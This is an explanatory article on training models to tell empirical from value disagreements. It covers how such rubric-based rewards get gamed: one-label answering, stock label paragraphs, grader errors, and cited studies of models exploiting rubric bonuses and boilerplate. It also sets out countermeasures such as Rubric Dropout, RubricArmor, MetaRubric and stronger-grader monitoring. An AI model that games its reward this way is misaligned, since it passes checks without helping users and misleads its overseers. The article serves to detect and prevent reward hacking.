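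The two versions need to be equivalent in every way that matters to the item. Reversing a forecast can turn a true statement into a false one, which should affect the accuracy score but not whether the forecast counts as empirical. Loaded words need counterparts of similar strength, and people from both sides should compare the versions before any grader sees them. A simpler variation changes only the labels, attributing the same forecast to Democrats in one version and Republicans in the other. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the label.

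The swap test can't replace the test with known faults, because a grader that passes every answer also treats both sides equally. The swap test also applies outside politics. In exploratory checks, Liu and colleagues noticed that English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers did, and that Spanish answers scored higher when the rubric was also in Spanish. A developer can test for this by translating an answer and changing nothing else.

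If the test reveals a gap, the developer can start by reading the grader's reasons for the pairs in which it graded the two answers differently. If they show that it accepts "deserve" as a factual word but not "has no business", the developer can add both sentences to the prompt as examples of value claims, then retest with new pairs. If the gap remains, the developer can try another grader or have people with different political views grade that item. Adding points to one side's answers is the wrong correction, because the grader in the example already treats correct answers fairly and a bonus for opponents would mostly help faulty answers pass.

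## How answers game the criterion and what limits it

A grader can treat both sides of a dispute alike and still reward unhelpful answers. Some of the easiest ways to earn points don't depend on the dispute. A model may reward hack by giving every dispute the same diagnosis (*one-label answering*), or by adding a paragraph of labels to an answer that is otherwise no better.

### Four cheap answers

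Suppose a town is arguing about whether to replace its lead water pipes, and one resident denies that lead harms children. An answer that calls everything a matter of values might say that the harm "depends on your perspective". This presents settled evidence as opinion, and a parent who believes it has no reason to get the tap water tested. Such answers describe findings as things that "some people believe" and imply that no study could change anyone's mind. They sound reasonable because people commonly attribute disagreements about risk to moral and cultural values, although these were never the largest source of conflict in the AI debates that Koçak and colleagues analysed.

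An answer that treats the whole disagreement as factual presents a value choice as an expert finding. Engineers can work out how much lead each plan would remove, but they have no special authority on whether households that have already replaced their own pipes should help pay for everyone else's. An answer that says "The studies show that the town should pay" gives that choice the engineers' authority. Typically, such an answer draws a "should" directly from a finding and describes opponents as people who haven't seen the data.

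Always saying "both" is harder to catch because many disputes do involve both. In a dispute of only one type, though, the answer invents the other. It claims a value disagreement between people who disagree only about a measurement, or a factual disagreement between people who already agree on every fact. The wording usually fits any topic, like the stock sentence that earned 0 out of 7.

A stock paragraph of labels is a longer version of the same thing: "Empirical questions: what effects the policy would have and what it would cost. Value questions: how to balance freedom, fairness and the common good. Definitional questions: what the key terms mean." Readers may trust the answer more because this looks like analysis, even if the rest of the answer treats a forecast about crime as mere prejudice. A developer can check whether the paragraph is generic by grading it alone against the answer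 key for an unrelated dispute and seeing whether it earns as many points as it does on the original key.

Each habit also distorts the distribution of labels over a large batch of answers. The first two make one label far more common in the answers than in the keys. The other two put both labels on nearly every answer, including those about single-type disputes. A model can classify the answers so that the labels can be counted. The prompt that Chen and colleagues used on Reddit posts is a possible starting point, since it defines a claim of fact as one that evidence, data or logic could in principle settle. But it allows only one label per post, so it can't record "both". It would be better to ask separately whether the answer says part of the dispute is empirical and whether it says part is about values.

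### What the labels look like over 100 disputes

Suppose that, according to the answer keys, 50 of 100 disputes are mixed, 35 are chiefly empirical and 15 are chiefly about values. The table shows how many disputes each answering strategy would label correctly. The last column averages the accuracy for the three classes, so each class counts equally regardless of its size. All the figures are illustrative.

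| Strategy | Mixed (of 50) | Empirical (of 35) | Values (of 15) | Accuracy | Average over classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "mixed" | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Always "empirical" | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35% | 33% |
| Always "values" | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15% | 33% |
| Random labels, in the same proportions as the keys | 25 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 39.5% | 33% |
| Model A | 48 | 10 | 2 | 60% | 46% |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60% | 61% |

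Ordinary accuracy makes "mixed" look like a fairly good answer to everything. The average over classes doesn't, because a model that always gives one label is right about all of one class and none of the other two:

(100% + 0% + 0%) / 3 = 33%

Models A and B have the same accuracy, but A labels almost every disagreement "mixed", while B is about equally accurate on every type.

The random strategy ignores the disputes and also averages 33%, but its labels match the keys' proportions perfectly, so checking the distribution alone would not catch it. A developer therefore needs to compare the labels with the keys dispute by dispute. Each answer in a small class also has a larger effect on the average. With only 15 disputes about values, one more correct answer about them raises the average by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for one more correct answer about a mixed dispute.

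### Why a better average doesn't change the training

The average over classes detects a model that gives every dispute the same label, but training doesn't use that average as the reward. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt. On a mixed dispute, an answer that says "mixed" scores higher than one that says "values", so training makes the "mixed" label more likely. If half the prompts are mixed disputes, half of them reinforce that label. A model that can't yet tell the types of dispute apart therefore gets the highest reward by always giving the most common label.

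The prompts on which "mixed" is wrong should push back, but they lose their effect as the habit grows. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general rule. If a share p of the answers to a prompt succeeds and the rest fail, the total weight that GRPO puts on the successful answers is proportional to

√(p(1 − p))

which is zero when all the answers fail. Suppose the model says "values" only 1% of the time, even on disputes about values. In about 85% of groups of sixteen answers, none will say it, and the label will contribute nothing to that update.

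When only one answer in the group says "values", it gets a very large boost. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that one success among sixteen receives √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the answers succeed. The boost is the same whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed, and with three labels to choose from, a blind guess is right a third of the time. It is much harder to guess that some opponents would accept a drug consumption site if crime didn't rise, which is a reason to reward naming the crux and not the label.

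The mix of prompts therefore has to change. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained a small model on 4,000 examples from four kinds of task. When three quarters of the examples were mathematics, the model did slightly better on mathematics than after balanced training, but its average over all the tests fell from 46.74% to 46.22%. The other skewed mixes had similar effects. The differences are small but in the expected direction.

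Multiplying the rewards for rare types, instead of finding more of them, has no effect in standard GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the multiplier. Zhou and colleagues leave out that division. For a type that makes up a share p of the prompts, their preferred multiplier is log(1 + 1/p), which is 1.10 for mixed disputes, 1.35 for empirical ones and 2.04 for those about values. Always saying "mixed" would then earn 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.55 per dispute, still more than always saying "empirical" (0.47) or "values" (0.31). A multiplier of 1/p would make all three equal, but it did worse on average in their experiments.

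Even after the prompts are balanced, the scoring can restore the incentive to always give the same label, because many rubric writers would give half credit for a label that is half right. The illustrative table shows the average credit for a model that always gives the same label.

| Fixed label | 50/35/15 mix, no partial credit | Equal mix, no partial credit | Equal mix, half credit | Equal mix, half credit and a half-point penalty for an invented part |
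|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mixed" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "Empirical" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Values" | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

With half credit, "mixed" is never completely wrong, so it becomes the safest answer again. If answers lose half a point for claiming an empirical or value part that the dispute doesn't have, a model that always gives the same label gets the same score whichever of the three labels it picks. It can then do better only by telling the disputes apart.

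### Errors by the grader and gaps in the rubric

An answer can earn undeserved points because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then regraded the answers with the same rubrics.

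One measure of grader error is the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. In the medical run with the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The strong grader greatly reduced the problem, but some of what it newly credited was still wrong.

The researchers also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. The most common cause, at 32.9%, was that the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. This matters for the seven-point scheme because each crux item requires an answer to both name a question and classify it correctly. A careless grader might give both points to an answer that mentions crime but misclassifies it as a matter of outlook. Another 21.1% of the errors came from accepting the right general topic in place of the precise claim, which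 would be like accepting "community concerns" in place of a forecast about crime.

Graders can give credit even when nothing in an answer satisfies the criterion. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. A stock paragraph of labels consists of the same sort of general statements.

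Models find some of these weaknesses sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a weakness into the reward by adding a bonus for a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. On one set of tasks, the model began exploiting the word bonus at around step 116 and the self-praise bonus at around step 478. Early in training, good answers had contained the rewarded words slightly more often than bad answers did, and self-praise less often. Good answers about disputes tend to contain words like "evidence" and "values", so models would probably be quick to exploit a grader that favours those words. The pattern comes from only six runs, and in two others the model never exploited the bonus.

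Even a perfect grader would miss what the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, frontier models judging with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the trained model on seven-point scales, scoring it 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

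A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a boilerplate disclaimer can satisfy the safety items in these rubrics, such as advising the user to consult a healthcare provider. The seven-point scheme is better balanced, since its two pitfalls carry 4 of the 11 points at stake, or 36%, but it does not penalize padding or inventing a further disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once, and their data show that quality declined as answers shifted towards completeness, but do not prove that the shift caused the decline.

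Adding up points also lets an answer make up for missing the main decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a small model trained on medical rubrics learned to do this. It met more of the rubric criteria, raising its score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which tested whether the answer got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

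The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing 300 of the original model's answers and regrading them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase caused. Anyone with a rubric for disputes can run the same check by adding a stock paragraph to some answers and deleting the crux from others.

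To fix this, they grouped the criteria so that a group earned its points only if the answer met all of them and avoided a named failure. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly changed that score, so a length limit alone wouldn't have helped. In the seven-point scheme, a developer could award the 4 points for the two cruxes only to answers that get both right. An answer that found one crux would then earn nothing for it, and early in training there might be too few successes to learn from.

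### Rubric Dropout, RubricArmor and MetaRubric

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout, one of several methods for making rubrics harder to exploit. It ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, and the same part for every answer to a given prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. They also scored answers with a stronger model that played no part in training. Without dropout, the stronger model's scores rose and then fell, while the training grader's kept rising. Late in training, many of the answers had become templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists.

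Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, while dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping 30–50% raised the stronger model's scores late in training by up to 3 points on a medical test and 7 on a science test. The best scores reached during training hardly changed, so the benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The method needs no extra grading.

Dropout, which removes criteria at random, probably can't stop a model from giving every disagreement the same label. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO standardises the rewards, dropout changes only the scale of the average comparison between answers. If always saying "mixed" earns the highest reward under the full rubric, it still does on average. The seven-point scheme also has only six items. If a step dropped three of them (the value crux, the comparison and the pitfall about settling values by evidence), an answer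 that treats everything as factual would earn 2 of the 3 remaining points.

RubricArmor repairs the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, which another model must confirm. A third model then revises the rubric so that the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.09% of the time on average, 3.12 percentage points more than the best competing method. Models trained with these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The evidence that the rubrics reduced reward hacking is indirect and consists mainly of results that held up after adjusting for length and formatting.

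This attack is easy to apply here. An answer about the public meeting could earn all 7 points and then add that the thirty residents worried about crime "really just dislike drug users". The prompt gives no reason to believe that claim, and none of the six items covers it. A new pitfall for unsupported claims about people's motives would catch it.

MetaRubric changes both the prompts and the grading. Fan and Yoon pair each prompt with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and give each version its own rubric. For each criterion, the grader scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether the available evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. The method also rewords vague criteria and gives more weight to the ones the model keeps failing.

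MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.00 to 20.40 percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed rubric. The largest gain came from a model that scored 51.60% with ordinary GRPO and 72.00% with MetaRubric, but the same model reached 70.80% with a different version of GRPO and none of MetaRubric's changes. Fan and Yoon trained each model only once per setting. They also kept the paired prompts in every test that removed part of the method, so their results don't show how much the pairs contributed.

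Nobody has reported testing any of the three on a criterion for separating empirical from value disagreement. The experiments covered medicine, science and general requests, so the sizes of the gains don't apply here. The ways models and graders failed are more likely to carry over, because a criterion about disputes also relies on a model to decide whether text meets a written requirement.

### Countermeasures and their costs

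The most useful change is to tie points to named content, as the seven-point scheme does. The grader should quote the sentence in which the answer names crime and treats it as a question for evidence, and give no points if it can't find one. A developer can test this by deleting the sentence and checking that the score drops. This method requires an answer key for every dispute, written by someone who knows the dispute. It may also fail a good answer that expresses the crux in an unexpected way.

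Another check uses paired prompts that look alike but have different cruxes. A second version of the public meeting could swap the numbers, so that thirty opponents object on principle and ten because of crime. An answer that says most opponents are worried about crime is right about the first meeting and wrong about the second. If a test gives credit only when the model gets both right, a model that always gives the same answer earns nothing, and one that guesses at random between the two answers earns credit a quarter of the time.

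Each pair needs two answer keys, and someone has to check that the versions differ only where they should. Swapping the same two numbers every time would teach the model to look for the larger number, so the pairs should vary in how they convey who believes what. For example, another version might have all forty opponents say they would object whatever happened to crime, so the crime forecast would no longer be a crux.

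The training set also needs enough disputes of a single type. Balancing the 100 disputes would take 15 more empirical disputes and 35 more about values. Discarding 55 instead would leave only 15 of each type. Disputes purely about values are hard to find, and a model may learn to recognise artificial ones by their style. If the same few are repeated, the model may memorise them. Balanced training might also lead a model to expect more of these disputes than its users bring, so the developer should test it on a realistic mix as well.

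Pitfall criteria come after that, because they work best against faults that someone has already seen and don't help against tricks that nobody has noticed yet. Besides the two in the seven-point scheme, useful ones would deduct points for inventing a disagreement that none of the parties has, or for listing types of question without naming any disputed claim. Each new pitfall requires another judgment for every answer and can wrongly penalize good answers.

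A second, stronger grader can reveal when the training grader's scores stop reflecting the quality of the answers. Yang and colleagues used one every 20 training steps. It cost about 20 times as much as the training grader, so they couldn't use it for every answer. If its scores fall while the training scores rise, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version of the model. The stronger grader must never supply the training reward, or the model will start to exploit its weaknesses too.

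Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alternative signal that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the model is to produce those answers when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. Both signals depend on the rubric, so neither can detect what the rubric leaves out.

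The developer needs people to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric or knowing which answer is which. The developer could ask them, "Which answer better helps you see what to look up and what to decide for yourself?" This is the slowest and most expensive check, so it can only be occasional. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If readers prefer the newer answer in 60 of 100 comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

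The choice of readers also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared science answers without a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. People may differ less, but for a political dispute the developer should look at each side's preferences separately. If readers from both sides prefer the older answers even though rubric scores have risen, the developer can best find the missing criterion by studying the pairs those readers compared.
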